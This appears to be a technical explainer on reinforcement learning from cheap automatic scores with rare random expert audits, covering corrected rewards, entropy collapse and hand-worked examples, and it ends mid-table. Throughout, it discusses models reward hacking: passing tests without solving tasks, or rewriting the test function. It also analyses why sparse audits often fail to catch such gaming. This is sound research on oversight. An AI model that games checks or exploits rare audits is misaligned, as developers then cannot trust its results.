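# Entropy collapse and premature convergence when expert audits are rare

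## Training on cheap scores with occasional expert audits

In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, some procedure gives each output a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the model so that highly rewarded outputs become more likely. Developers of language models rely on it for mathematics and programming, where a computer can check an answer with little computation by comparing the final number with a known solution or running the code against tests. This is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

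An answer can pass the check and still be wrong. For example, code can pass the available tests and fail on inputs those tests omit, as Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) describe in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*. More crudely, in a programming environment used in *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a model can write its own version of the testing function, which the grader then runs. For ordinary software work, the best measure of the gap between passing tests and producing acceptable code is METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers of open-source projects review 296 AI-written code changes. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the automatic tests. That figure is adjusted for the maintainers' own inconsistency, since they accepted only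 68% of a set of human-written changes that their projects had merged. The newest model in the sample dates from 2025, so the share may well be smaller for current models.

Expert review of every answer would close the gap, but training runs are too large for it. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a run of 10,400 steps with 512 outputs per step, or about 5.3 million outputs. Suppose a developer trains a coding model on that scale, runs a quick test on every answer, and sends a random one in a thousand to an experienced programmer. The programmer reads about 5,300 answers over the run, or about one every two steps. The test result is the *cheap score*, the programmer's judgement of an answer is an *audit*, and the probability that an answer is audited is the *audit rate*, ρ, which here is 0.001.

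Labelling a small random sample is an old idea in AI oversight. Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* adds that the random choice must come after the model has produced its output, and that the model must be unable to predict it. The labelled outputs then cannot differ noticeably from the rest, so a model that behaves well on the labelled ones must behave well in general. This argument assumes a model that already behaves well when labelled. Whether training with rare labels ever produces such a model is a separate and harder question.

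### Policies, rewards and updates

A *policy* is the model seen as a probability distribution over outputs. For the coding model it helps to sort the possible answers into two behaviours: A, solving the task, and B, writing code that only gets through the quick test. The policy gives them probabilities π(A) and π(B). Behind each probability sits an adjustable number, the *logit* θ, and a formula called the *softmax* turns logits into probabilities:

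π(b) = exp(θ_b) / Σ_c exp(θ_c)

Logits of 0 for A and 2 for B give probabilities of 0.12 and 0.88. Only the difference between the logits matters, so logits of 5 and 7 give the same policy. In a real language model, a network with billions of parameters computes logits for tokens (words or pieces of words). The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The two-behaviour version leaves out these details and is small enough to work through by hand.

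Training algorithms usually use the *advantage* rather than the raw reward. The advantage is how much better an output did than some reference level, such as the average of the other outputs for the same prompt. In an example from *Long-MDR* (Tai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), two outputs with rewards of 0.80 and 0.30 have advantages of +0.50 and −0.50, while two outputs with equal rewards have advantages of zero, so the model learns nothing from them. GRPO, the common algorithm that DeepSeek-AI used, also divides the advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This makes a gap of 0.02 count as much as a gap of 0.50, which causes problems for audits.

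The basic learning rule is the *policy gradient*. For each sampled output, the algorithm finds the change in parameters that would make that output more probable, multiplies it by the advantage, averages over the batch, and takes a small step. In the notation of Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, with step size α, N samples a_i, rewards r and reference level b, the rule is

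θ_new = θ_old + (α/N) Σ_i (r(a_i) − b) ∇ log π(a_i)

With a softmax over behaviours, one sample of B with advantage Adv changes B's logit by α · Adv · (1 − π(B)) and every other logit by −α · Adv · π(other), where α is the step size. For example, if the policy chooses A and B with equal probability, α is 0.1 and the advantage is +0.5, then B's logit rises by 0.025, A's falls by 0.025, and π(B) goes from 0.500 to about 0.512.

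The policy itself generates the outputs in this rule, so every update changes the data used for the next one, whereas in most machine learning the data stay fixed. A behaviour with probability 0.01 appears about five times in a batch of 512, and a programmer who reads one answer in a thousand sees it about once in two hundred batches. Moya and colleagues point out that wrong answers which pass the check can therefore reinforce themselves, because the more of them the policy produces, the more they contribute to the next update. Chung and colleagues describe the same coupling as a vicious cycle in which a bad update makes the policy worse, and the policy then produces worse data.

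*Policy entropy* measures how spread out the policy is:

H = −Σ_b π(b) log π(b)

For two behaviours at 50% each, H = log 2 ≈ 0.69 with natural logarithms. At 90% and 10% it is 0.33, at 99% and 1% it is 0.056, and for a deterministic policy it is zero. Language-model researchers normally calculate entropy over the next token, then average it across the tokens of a response and across a dataset, as *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) explains. *What Broke & Why* (2026), an account of practical lessons from training runs, describes a search agent whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 in 250 steps, by which point it had stopped exploring. Token entropy and entropy over behaviours can diverge. For example, a coding model may keep token entropy high by varying its variable names and comments, while every program it writes is a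 version of B.

### The corrected reward

Let Y be the true reward of an output, meaning what the expert would say about it, and let Ỹ be the cheap score. Let V equal 1 if the expert audits the output and 0 otherwise, with probability ρ of being 1 whatever the output is. An obvious scheme is to use Y where there is an audit and Ỹ everywhere else. Its expected value is ρY + (1 − ρ)Ỹ, which at ρ = 0.001 is 99.9% cheap score. The rare audits need more weight, and there are two standard ways to give it to them:

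R₁ = VY/ρ

R₂ = Ỹ + V(Y − Ỹ)/ρ

Both have the right expectation. For a given output Y and Ỹ are fixed and E[V] = ρ, so:

E[R₁] = ρY/ρ = Y

E[R₂] = Ỹ + ρ(Y − Ỹ)/ρ = Y

*Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, 2026) proves a general version in which any guess g can replace Ỹ, provided g does not depend on the current audit. Setting g = 0 gives the first formula. The proof still holds when some outputs are more likely to be audited than others, as long as the divisor is each output's own audit probability.

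The cheap score's mistakes do not change the expected reward, but they do add noise. Wang gives the variance for a fixed output as (1/ρ − 1)(Y − g)², and at ρ = 0.001 the first factor is 999. Suppose a wrong program passes the quick test, so that Ỹ = 1 and Y = 0. Under R₂ it gets +1 with probability 0.999 and 1 − 1,000 = −999 with probability 0.001. The average is zero, but the model may receive many +1s before the first −999. Under R₁ a wrong program always gets zero, and the noise falls on correct programs, which get 1,000 with probability 0.001 and zero otherwise. So R₁ gives the model no push between audits, while R₂ pushes it toward whatever the cheap score favors. R₂ has no noise where the cheap score is right, so it is preferable when the quick test is mostly good.

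Wang compared these rewards while training a small language model on arithmetic. Each prompt included a classmate's suggested answer, which was right only 30% of the time, and half of the cheap score rewarded agreement with that suggestion. Training on the cheap score alone lowered accuracy from a peak of 82% to 32%, as the model learned to copy; in two of the three runs, accuracy was highest before training began. Accuracy also ended at 32% when 5% of responses were checked and given the true reward in place of the cheap score. With the same share of checks, R₂ ended at 96.5% and R₁ at 97.5%, close to the 98% reached by checking every response. This is good evidence that the weighting works, but the model had half a billion parameters and the audit rate was fifty times that of the coding example.

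### What unbiasedness guarantees

The policy-gradient rule is linear in the reward, so an unbiased reward gives the same expected update, at the current policy, as auditing every output. Li and colleagues prove this for advantages measured from the group average, but the proof fails when the algorithm also divides by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does. The correction is very large and is applied to one output before the division, which limits its effect. In a group of 16, the normalised advantage can never fall below −3.75, so a correction of −999 has hardly more effect than one of −99. For a group of eight with four wrong-but-passing answers and four failures, Li and colleagues calculate a total push on the wrong answers of +0.468 without audits and −0.468 with a full audit. With randomly audited and reweighted rewards at a 28% audit rate, the total is +0.016, so the correction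 nearly cancels the push instead of reversing it.

Other standard parts of training break the guarantee less noticeably. Wang notes that clipping in PPO (a widely used algorithm that limits the size of each update), repeated passes over the same batch, and learned estimates of future reward all bias the update even when every reward is exact.

Even if the expected update is exactly right, the guarantee covers only one step from a given policy. A training run is a single random sequence of steps, each of which changes what the model samples next. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021) describes this as a coupling of sampling and updating. The run's outcome is not an average over all the sequences that could have occurred. Chung and colleagues show that, for one kind of update, the policy can approach the best behaviour in expectation while some runs settle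 permanently on a worse one.

The noise measurably hurts language models too. In a number-puzzle task, Li and colleagues audited about 28% of the answers that passed the cheap check. Two unbiased corrections nearly eliminated cheating, but the trained models answered 6 to 12 percentage points fewer new problems correctly than models trained with a deliberately biased audit scheme on the same budget. A full audit, whose update the corrections match on average, came within about two points of the biased scheme. The loss therefore came from the corrections' randomness and how they spread the audits, rather than from the average update. The factor 1/ρ − 1 is 2.6 at a 28% audit rate and nearly 400 times larger at a rate of one in a thousand.

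### Audits from the start and audits that come late

In Wang's arithmetic runs, audits were part of the reward from the first step, so the first corrections arrived while the policy still had high entropy and had not yet formed wrong habits. Success then depends on whether enough audits arrive before the policy converges.

Audits may also start late or pause, for instance because the developer notices cheating halfway through training or temporarily runs out of expert time. By the time they start or resume, the policy has already moved toward the cheap score, so each audit has less effect. In the earlier formula for one sample, an audited instance of B with an advantage of −999 lowers B's logit by about 500α if π(B) is 0.5, but only by about α if π(B) is 0.999. Updates from the cheap score shrink in the same proportion, so a nearly deterministic policy hardly moves in either direction.

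Li and colleagues began their audits after 80 unaudited steps in one environment and 32 in the other, when about a quarter of the outputs were cheats. The policy therefore still had plenty of alternatives to shift toward. These experiments tested catching a problem midway, which is a different task from rescuing a policy that produces almost nothing but cheats, because auditors can only judge what the policy still samples.

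### Entropy collapse and premature convergence

In *entropy collapse*, policy entropy falls to near zero before the policy has learned better behaviour. In *premature convergence*, the policy settles on an inferior behaviour, whatever its entropy. Authors often use the first term for both, but the distinction matters when training relies on an easily computed score that can be wrong.

Low entropy alone is not a problem. A coding model that solves the task 99.9% of the time has an entropy over behaviours of 0.008, the same as one that games the quick test 99.9% of the time. Tai and colleagues, who trained agents to do long web research, write that "policy convergence and entropy collapse are not the same event", and they diagnose collapse only when a sustained fall in entropy coincides with a plateau in reward. High entropy does not rule out gaming, since a model that divides its answers evenly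 among three ways of gaming the test has an entropy of log 3 ≈ 1.10 and a true reward of zero.

In *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) prefer the second term for much the same reason, and they support this preference with an experiment. They trained an eight-billion-parameter model on the ordinary reward, and in two further runs rewarded entropy for the first 500 steps before switching back to the ordinary reward. Entropy rose in both runs, but after another 500 steps neither had reached a higher plateau than the ordinary run. They allow that other uses of entropy might work better. Their study did not involve rare audits, so it shows only that temporarily raising the policy's entropy need not change where training ends up.

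The diagnostic of Tai and colleagues is also ambiguous when the plotted reward is the cheap score, because a model that has learned to solve every task and one that has learned to game every test both show low entropy and a flat, high score. Moya and colleagues prove that no analysis of the prompts, responses and cheap scores can distinguish the two, since that record would be the same in either case. Audits can distinguish them, but slowly. At one audit every two steps, a hundred audits take about 200 steps to collect and determine the true success rate only to within about ten percentage points.

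## How reward training lowers policy entropy

Entropy falls in most training runs, even though the reward formulas contain no entropy term. A reward changes the logits, which set the probabilities and therefore the entropy. For a small update, the change in entropy reduces to a single covariance.

### The entropy change after one small update

Suppose an update adds α·d_b to the logit of each behaviour b, where α is the step size. Differentiating the softmax gives the change in each probability:

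Δπ(b) ≈ α π(b) (d_b − d̄), where d̄ = Σ_c π(c) d_c

A behaviour therefore gains probability only if its logit rises by more than the policy's average. Small changes in the probabilities change H = −Σ π log π by −Σ Δπ(b) (log π(b) + 1). The probabilities still sum to one, so their changes sum to zero and the "+1" drops out. Substituting the first formula gives:

ΔH ≈ −α Σ_b π(b) (d_b − d̄) log π(b) = −α Cov(log π(b), d_b)

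The covariance, taken over behaviours drawn from the policy, is positive if the largest increases go to behaviours that are already likely, and entropy then falls. *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) states this result, adapting an earlier derivation by Jiacai Liu. The result assumes that each behaviour has its own logit, whereas all outputs of a language model share the same parameters. It also ignores terms of order α², and *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) shows that the error is of this order.

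In this example, a coding model solves the task (A) with probability 0.1, games the quick test (B) with probability 0.7, and fails the test (C) with probability 0.2. Its entropy is 0.802. The logit changes below follow from the earlier rule for one sampled output, with α · Adv = 0.1.

| Behaviour | π | log π | Logit change after rewarding B | Logit change after rewarding A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
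| B, games the test | 0.7 | −0.357 | +0.03 | −0.07 |
| C, fails the test | 0.2 | −1.609 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| A, solves the task | 0.1 | −2.303 | −0.01 | +0.09 |

The covariance is the average product of the log-probability and the logit change, minus the product of their averages, where the logit change includes the step size. For B it is 0.0013 − (−0.802)(0.016) = 0.0141, so entropy falls to about 0.788. For A it is 0.0032 − (−0.802)(−0.044) = −0.0321, so entropy rises to about 0.834. Recomputing the softmax exactly gives the same entropies.

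Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, show that raising a single logit lowers entropy if that behaviour's probability is above e^(−H) and raises entropy if it is below. In the example e^(−H) is 0.45, so only B is above the threshold. Training on a sampled output also moves the other logits, which shifts the threshold somewhat. Penalising a likely behaviour raises entropy, and penalising a rare one lowers it, so an audit that catches B tends to spread the policy out again.

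Wang and colleagues also prove that these effects cancel on average if every output has the same advantage. In the example, rewarding C would raise entropy by 0.0332, and 0.7 × (−0.0141) + 0.2 × 0.0332 + 0.1 × 0.0321 is zero up to rounding. Entropy changes in expectation only because outputs receive different rewards. The quick test gives 1 to both A and B and 0 to C, which lowers entropy by about 0.007 in expectation. The true reward, which an expert would assign, is 1 for A alone. From the same starting policy, it raises entropy by about 0.003 in expectation, and it continues to raise entropy at least until A becomes the likely behaviour. Between audits, the corrected reward R₂ has the same effect as the quick test's score.

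### Why the process feeds itself

A likely behaviour comes up in more samples, so it receives more updates. Cui and colleagues show that, averaged over samples, the policy gradient changes the logit of a behaviour b by α · π(b) · Adv(b), where α is the learning rate, π(b) is the probability of b, and Adv(b) is its advantage. *CGL* (2026), a paper on training models to operate graphical interfaces, calls this the Matthew effect, after the biblical line that those who have will be given more.

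The effect can make a correct behaviour less likely even when the quick test gives it the maximum score. Under that test the average reward is 0.8, so A and B both have an advantage of +0.2 and C has −0.8. With α = 0.1, the expected update raises B's logit by 0.014 and A's by 0.002, and lowers C's by 0.016. The average logit change, weighted by the policy's probabilities, is +0.0068. A's logit rises by less than this average, so its probability falls from 0.1000 to 0.0995, while B's rises from 0.700 to 0.705. The next step therefore samples B slightly more often and A slightly less. The process slows only when C has become rare, because nearly every output then scores 1 and the advantages shrink toward zero.

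The factor π(b) comes from the ordinary policy gradient. In the natural policy gradient, which needs more compute and is rarely used for language models, the logit change is α · Adv(b). A and B would then keep their ratio of one to seven under the quick test. Entropy would still fall, because the failing answers have negative advantage and are rarer than the typical output.

### Entropy and accuracy in eleven models

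Cui and colleagues tested the covariance result on the model Qwen2.5-7B, treating each whole response as one behaviour. The measured covariance and the fall in entropy followed similar curves. The covariance started large and then shrank, but it stayed positive throughout training, so entropy kept falling. It was higher on easy prompts, where the model's likely answers were more often right. It also varied widely across tokens. At the first training step, it averaged 0.003 over all tokens but 5.65 over the top 0.02%. The paper's two remedies, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, restrain updates on these high-covariance tokens.

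The covariance analysis grew out of a broader set of runs that trained 11 base models from the Qwen2.5, Mistral, LLaMA and DeepSeek-Math families, ranging from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and programming tasks with automatic checks. The runs used no entropy bonus and no penalty for moving away from the original model. On average, 73% of the total fall in entropy and 76% of the total gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 steps. By step 800, the figures were 94% and 93%. If audits begin a third of the way through such a run, the policy has already lost nearly all the entropy it will lose.

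Across these runs, accuracy on held-out problems, R, closely followed a curve with two fitted constants:

R = −a · exp(H) + b

Cui and colleagues relate accuracy R to policy entropy by the formula R = −a·exp(H) + b, where H is the average entropy per token and a and b are fitted constants. Lowering H from 1 to 0.5 adds 1.07a to accuracy, and lowering it from 0.5 to 0 adds another 0.65a. At zero entropy, accuracy reaches the formula's ceiling of b − a. For the Qwen2.5 models, they fitted the curve to the first 36 training steps and predicted the next 200 with a typical error of 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in programming. Changing the training algorithm did not change the constants, which suggests that they depend on the model and the data.

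The fit forecasts well, but it is weaker evidence that entropy limits accuracy. Entropy fell steadily and accuracy rose steadily in the same runs, so a smooth curve can connect them whichever one drives the other. Cui and colleagues say the pattern may not be universal, since studies with other models or with data from outside the current policy found different patterns. When they deliberately raised entropy, they saw no relation between its level and the model's performance. They also chose tasks with reliable checks to avoid reward hacking. With a score that can be wrong, a policy could lose the same entropy and raise only that score, without becoming more accurate.

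### Which tokens lower entropy

The covariance formula needs an advantage for every possible token, including those the model did not sample, and GRPO does not provide these. Wang and colleagues derive a version for a single sampled token a:

ΔH ≈ −α · Adv · (S_a − S̄), where S_b = π(b)(H + log π(b))

S̄ is the average of S under the policy. The sign of S_a depends on whether the token's probability is above or below e^(−H).

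They checked the rule by discarding selected updates while training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Entropy fell when they kept only the rewarded tokens with positive S and rose when they kept only those with negative S. For penalised tokens the results were reversed. Dropping the rewarded tokens with positive S made entropy rise uncontrollably. This is better evidence than a correlation because the experimenters changed the supposed cause. The rule also predicted the direction of change in a real network, which eases the worry about shared parameters. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR from a Gradient-Preserving Perspective*, reach the same four cases by a similar calculation and confirm them with separate training runs for likely and unlikely tokens.

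Wang and colleagues propose that entropy falls steadily in ordinary training because models mostly get correct answers by giving "safe", high-probability responses, while exploratory responses are more often wrong. Training therefore mainly rewards likely tokens and penalizes unlikely ones, and both lower entropy. A proxy score can add to this effect if the model finds an easy way to game it, because responses that use the trick soon become high-probability too.

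Their remedy drops the penalised tokens that have an unusually large effect on entropy. On a 14-billion-parameter model, it raised average accuracy on 500 held-out mathematics problems from 53% to between 60% and 62%. On problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the gain was only about one point.

### Clipping, reused batches and narrow data

In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) looked for the training choices that make policy entropy fall faster. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on about 17,000 mathematics problems and varied one choice at a time.

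The first was *clipping*, which limits how far an update can move a token's probability. GRPO divides the token's current probability by its probability when the batch was sampled, and ignores any update that would push this ratio further outside set limits, usually 0.8 and 1.2. A rewarded token that started with a probability of 0.01 therefore stops gaining at about 0.012, while one that started at 0.8 can reach 0.96. The upper limit mostly restricts gains for rare tokens, which would have raised entropy. Raising it to 1.28 left the model with an entropy of 0.54 at the end of training, against 0.018 with the usual limits. Lowering the lower limit to 0.72 reduced entropy, because it lets penalised rare tokens fall further. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that the limits cap how much any one token can change entropy.

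The second choice was how many updates to make from each batch. The first update changes the policy, so later updates use *off-policy* data, which come from an earlier version of the policy. With the usual clipping limits, going from one update per batch to four lowered the final entropy from 0.118 to 0.018. With the raised upper limit, entropy was already rising, and extra updates made it rise faster. Reusing a batch therefore amplifies the existing trend in entropy. It also raised the training reward, but average accuracy on the mathematics tests improved by less than a point.

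Less varied training data also lowered entropy. Jin and colleagues grouped the 17,000 problems by similarity and trained a model on 616 from the nine largest groups. Final entropy was 0.024, compared with 0.118 for the full set. Average accuracy was slightly higher, but the model solved fewer distinct problems when given many attempts.

| Training setup | Final entropy | Average accuracy (%) | Solved at least once in 64 attempts (%) |
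|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | not given | 20.4 | 68.4 |
| One update per batch | 0.118 | 44.1 | 74.4 |
| One update per batch, 616 similar problems | 0.024 | 45.1 | 69.6 |
| Four updates per batch | 0.018 | 45.0 | 71.3 |
| Upper clipping limit raised | 0.539 | 44.0 | 73.8 |
| Lower clipping limit lowered | 0.016 | 43.9 | 67.8 |
| No tokens with negative advantage | 0.015 | 42.3 | 67.7 |
| No tokens with positive advantage | 0.884 | 42.7 | 73.5 |
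| Entropy-guided reweighting | 0.187 | 45.7 | 73.2 |

*Results from Jin and colleagues, averaged over five mathematics benchmarks.*

Jin and colleagues conclude, from the two runs that left out one kind of token, that tokens with positive advantages are the main cause of entropy collapse. They argue that a model mostly samples likely tokens, in both right and wrong answers, so rewarding these tokens concentrates the policy further and penalising them spreads it out. This pattern is typical of language-model samples but need not hold for every policy. In the three-behaviour example, about 80% of the expected fall in entropy under the quick test comes from penalising C, because the failing answers in that example are the unlikely ones.

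*Positive-Advantage Reweighting*, a remedy for entropy collapse, multiplies the training loss on positive-advantage tokens by a weight λ between 0 and 1. One version leaves these tokens out for the first half of training and then raises λ steadily to 1. Another raises λ from epoch to epoch. The entropy-guided version raises λ by 0.05 when entropy is above a target of 0.2 and lowers it by 0.05 when entropy is below the target. This version held entropy near the target and had the best average accuracy on the mathematics benchmarks, though it beat ordinary training with four updates per batch by less than one point. On tests outside mathematics, it scored 1.7 points lower than that run.

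All these runs used math problems with checkable answers. If a cheap score passed both A and B, lowering λ would weaken the reinforcement of both. This could keep A in the policy for longer, but it would not show which of the two is right.

### When falling entropy is harmful

Falling entropy may just be a normal result of learning, since training on even a perfect reward eventually brings entropy close to zero. In Cui and colleagues' runs, most of the accuracy gain occurred at the same time as most of the entropy loss.

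The objection is right about many individual runs, but the link between entropy and performance is not stable. Jin and colleagues measured the rank correlation between the two during training, where +1 means that they always rise and fall together and −1 that they always move in opposite directions. For average accuracy, it was −0.89 on a programming benchmark, +0.63 on a test of following instructions, and between −0.15 and +0.42 on five mathematics benchmarks. The correlation also depended on the measure of performance. On AMC 2023, a set of competition problems, it was −0.13 with average accuracy and +0.59 with the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts. Learning also does not require entropy to collapse. When Jin and colleagues held entropy near its starting level with an adaptive entropy bonus, accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems kept rising and ended above that of the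 run without the bonus.

A policy can gain average accuracy while losing the ability to solve some problems. Two of the low-entropy runs in the table, the one with the lowered clipping limit and the one without negative-advantage tokens, more than doubled the original model's average accuracy. But given 64 attempts per problem, they solved a slightly smaller share of problems than the original model did. They became much more reliable on problems the original model sometimes solved, and lost some that it had solved only rarely. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) likewise finds that rare solutions and steps where a model checks its own work tend to appear where entropy is high, though this is only a correlation.

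A fall in entropy is harmful when it takes probability away from a behaviour that is better by the true reward but that the policy has not yet learned. If the lost probability came from wrong answers, the fall is ordinary learning. In the three-behaviour example, the quick test lowers both entropy and A's probability, so the fall is harmful even though the policy's score on the quick test improves. This kind of loss is hard to notice when audits are rare, because few audits will have checked A while it was still fairly common.

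A harmful fall in entropy also makes later correction slower. Chen and colleagues cite a result by Han Shen that the length of the expected policy gradient is at most twice the policy entropy. With rewards between 0 and 1, this limit is 1.39 for a policy split evenly between A and B, and about 0.016 for one that games the test 99.9% of the time. The same limit applies to the expected gradient of the corrected reward.

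## How many audits arrive before the policy settles

An audit can redirect training only while the better behaviour still has some probability, so the number of audits that arrive before that probability is gone matters more than the total over the whole run. The figures below come from a hand calculation for a policy with two behaviours. They use round numbers chosen for illustration, not data from a training run.

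Let A be the wrong behaviour, with a proxy score of 1 and a true reward of 0. Let B be the right one, with a proxy score of 0.5 and a true reward of 1. (In the earlier coding example, A was the right one.) B might be a correct program that loses points on the quick test for running slowly. The policy starts by choosing each behaviour with probability 50% and produces N = 8 outputs per step. The audit rate ρ is 0.001, the step size η is 1, and the algorithm uses the corrected reward R₂ without subtracting a reference level.

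The expected update favours B from the first step. But at this rate an audit arrives once every 125 steps on average, and until the first one, the updates depend only on the cheap scores, which favour A by Δ = 0.5.

### The time A needs to reach 99%

Let u be the log-odds of A, log(π(A)/π(B)), which is also the difference between the two logits. An average policy-gradient step raises A's logit by ηπ(A) times A's advantage over the policy's average score, which with two behaviours is Δπ(B). B's logit falls by as much, so

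du/dt = 2ηΔ π(A)π(B)

Lattimore (2026), in *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, derives the same average drift. For a softmax, π(A)π(B) = 1/(2 + 2 cosh u), so the equation becomes (1 + cosh u) du = ηΔ dt. Integrating from u = 0 gives

t = (u + sinh u)/(ηΔ)

At 99%, u is log 99 ≈ 4.60 and sinh u is about 49.5, so t ≈ 54.1/0.5 ≈ 108 steps. By then the policy has produced about 865 outputs, and there is about a 42% chance (0.999^865) that the expert has audited none of them.

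Integrating Nπ(B) over the same period gives the expected number of B outputs, N(u + 1 − e^(−u))/(2ηΔ). By step 108 this is about 45, so the expected number of audits of B is 0.045. More than half of those 45 outputs appear in the first 13 steps, by which time A has reached 90%. In about 96% of runs, the expert has seen no examples of the right behaviour by the time A reaches 99%.

### Faster updates and the Borel–Cantelli lemma

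Under the natural policy gradient, the logit change lacks the factor π(b), so u grows by ηΔ = 0.5 per step. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* describes this method as the prototype for practical methods such as PPO. The probability of A reaches 99% in about nine steps, with a 93% chance that no audit has occurred by then.

B's probability at step t is 1/(1 + e^(t/2)), which shrinks almost geometrically. If training on the proxy score never stopped, the expected number of B outputs would be N log 2/(ηΔ), or about 11. (Summing over steps instead of integrating gives 13.) With one output in 1,000 audited, the expected number of audits of B would be about 0.011.

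According to the Borel–Cantelli lemma, if the probabilities of a sequence of events add up to a finite number, then with probability 1 only finitely many of the events happen. The sampling probabilities here depend on what the policy sampled before, but an extended version of the lemma covers that case. *Small steps no more* (2025) uses it to show that a policy samples a behaviour infinitely often exactly when the behaviour's sampling probabilities add up to infinity. Under the natural gradient, B's sampling probabilities add up to a finite number, so the policy eventually stops producing B, probably early. Once A has reached 99%, the expected number of further B outputs is 0.16, so there is an 85% chance that B never appears again unless A is audited.

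Under the ordinary policy gradient, B's probability shrinks only about as fast as 1/t. (The next section covers the *committal rate*, which measures this difference between algorithms.) The sum of 1/t grows without limit, so B keeps appearing, but the sum grows only logarithmically. With the cheap score alone, B would appear about 82 times in a run of 10,400 steps, like the one DeepSeek-AI described. One expected audit requires 1,000 appearances, which would take about 10^54 steps.

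### What an audit of A achieves

The expert does not need to see B to correct the policy, since audits of A also help. An audited A has a corrected reward of 1 − 1/ρ = −999. Spread over a batch of N outputs, this changes u by about

−2(1 − π(A))/(ρN)

which is −250(1 − π(A)) in the example. At 50% the change is −125, enough to make A vanish. At 99% it is −2.5, which leaves A at 89%. It falls below 1 once 1 − π(A) is under ρN/2, or 0.004 here. The change in A's probability fades faster still. Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers*, show that for a small update it is proportional to π(1 − π)², up to a factor of at most two.

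| Share of A | Steps to get there on the cheap score | B outputs so far | Change in u from one audit of A | Average steps back to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 13 | 25 | −25 | 7 |
| 99% | 108 | 45 | −2.5 | 54 |
| 99.9% | 1,013 | 63 | −0.25 | 506 |
| 99.99% | 10,017 | 82 | −0.025 | 5,009 |

The last column uses the same formula for t with the true gap of 1 in B's favour. Each extra nine makes the average recovery take about ten times as long.

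These recovery times are based on the average update, which few runs follow. In the 54 steps after A reaches 99%, about 65% of runs receive no audit and keep moving toward A, while a single audit of B would send a run almost entirely to B. In units of π(A)π(B), the cheap score moves u by an average of +1 per step, audits of A by −2 and audits of B by −1, for a total of −2. At 99.99%, audits of B are so rare that about 92% of runs would recover without one. The average drift without audits of B is only −1, so those runs need roughly 10,000 steps and 80 audits, twice the time in the table.

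When audits run from the start, the ordinary gradient does fairly well in this two-behaviour example. An audit of A lowers its probability below 50% if it arrives before about step 68, though 58% of runs have had no audit by then. A first audit at step 125, the average wait, only lowers the probability from 99.1% to 93%. A second audit within the next 50 steps would bring it below 50%, and there is about a one in three chance of getting one. A run therefore gets several fair chances to correct the policy. The policy would hardly ever reach 99.99%, because the expert would have audited it about 80 times on the way. It could easily get there if the audits started 10,000 steps late.

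Under the natural gradient, each audit of A still lowers u by about 125 even when the policy has almost stopped producing B. With only two behaviours, one such audit would restore B however late it came.

### A third behaviour

The problem is worse if the policy can shift to another wrong behaviour. Suppose this behaviour, C, has a true reward of 0 and a proxy score of 0.8, which ranks it between A and B. Suppose also that training has brought the policy to 90% A, 9% C and 1% B when the expert audits an instance of A.

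The penalty raises the other logits in proportion to their behaviours' probabilities, so C's rises nine times as much as B's. For a small penalty, the formula of Zhang and colleagues implies that both become more likely, with C getting 94% of the probability that A loses and B getting 6%. A real audit here is far from small. The reward of −999 lowers A's logit by 12.5 and raises C's by 11.2 and B's by 1.2:

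| Behaviour | Cheap score | True reward | Before the audit | After a small penalty | After the full audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 90% | falls | almost 0% |
| C | 0.8 | 0 | 9% | gains 94% of A's loss | 99.9995% |
| B | 0.5 | 1 | 1% | gains 6% of A's loss | 0.0005% |

The expert was right to penalise A, but the penalty made the right behaviour about 2,000 times rarer. A small penalty on A would have raised entropy, but this one was too large and left the policy nearly deterministic. Auditing C would now hardly change the policy, for the same reason that late audits of A hardly changed the two-behaviour policy. Even if the expert audited everything from then on, B and C would take about 98,000 steps on average to become equally likely again.

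*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this general pattern the squeezing effect: when one option is penalized, the options that are already likely gain the most probability. Whether this does harm depends on which options are already likely. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained two models on mathematics problems using only penalties for wrong answers. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the share of problems solved rose at every number of attempts they tested, up to 256. They explain that penalties shift probability toward other plausible answers, "guided by the model's prior beliefs". This helps if the model's second choice is often right. In the A/B/C example, the cheap score has already shaped the second choice, which is wrong.

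The average update still points toward B because the average includes audits of B. But with the policy at 90%, 9% and 1%, the expert audits A ninety times as often as B, and a single audit of A is enough to cause premature convergence.

The natural gradient handles this audit better. It lowers only A's logit, so C and B keep their ratio of nine to one and B rises to 10%. But that ratio depends on how long the policy has been training on the cheap score. If C and B start with equal shares, the odds of C over B grow by a factor of e^0.3 per step and reach about 2 × 10^16 to one after 125 steps.

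### Other audit rates and batch sizes

The audit rate and batch size affect how many audits arrive before A reaches 99%, but not the average time A takes to get there, because only the cheap score affects the policy before an audit. The table uses the two-behaviour example again.

| Audit rate ρ | Outputs per step N | Expected audits in 108 steps | Chance of no audit | Expected audits of B in 108 steps | Expected audits of B ever, natural gradient |
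|---|---|---|---|---|---|
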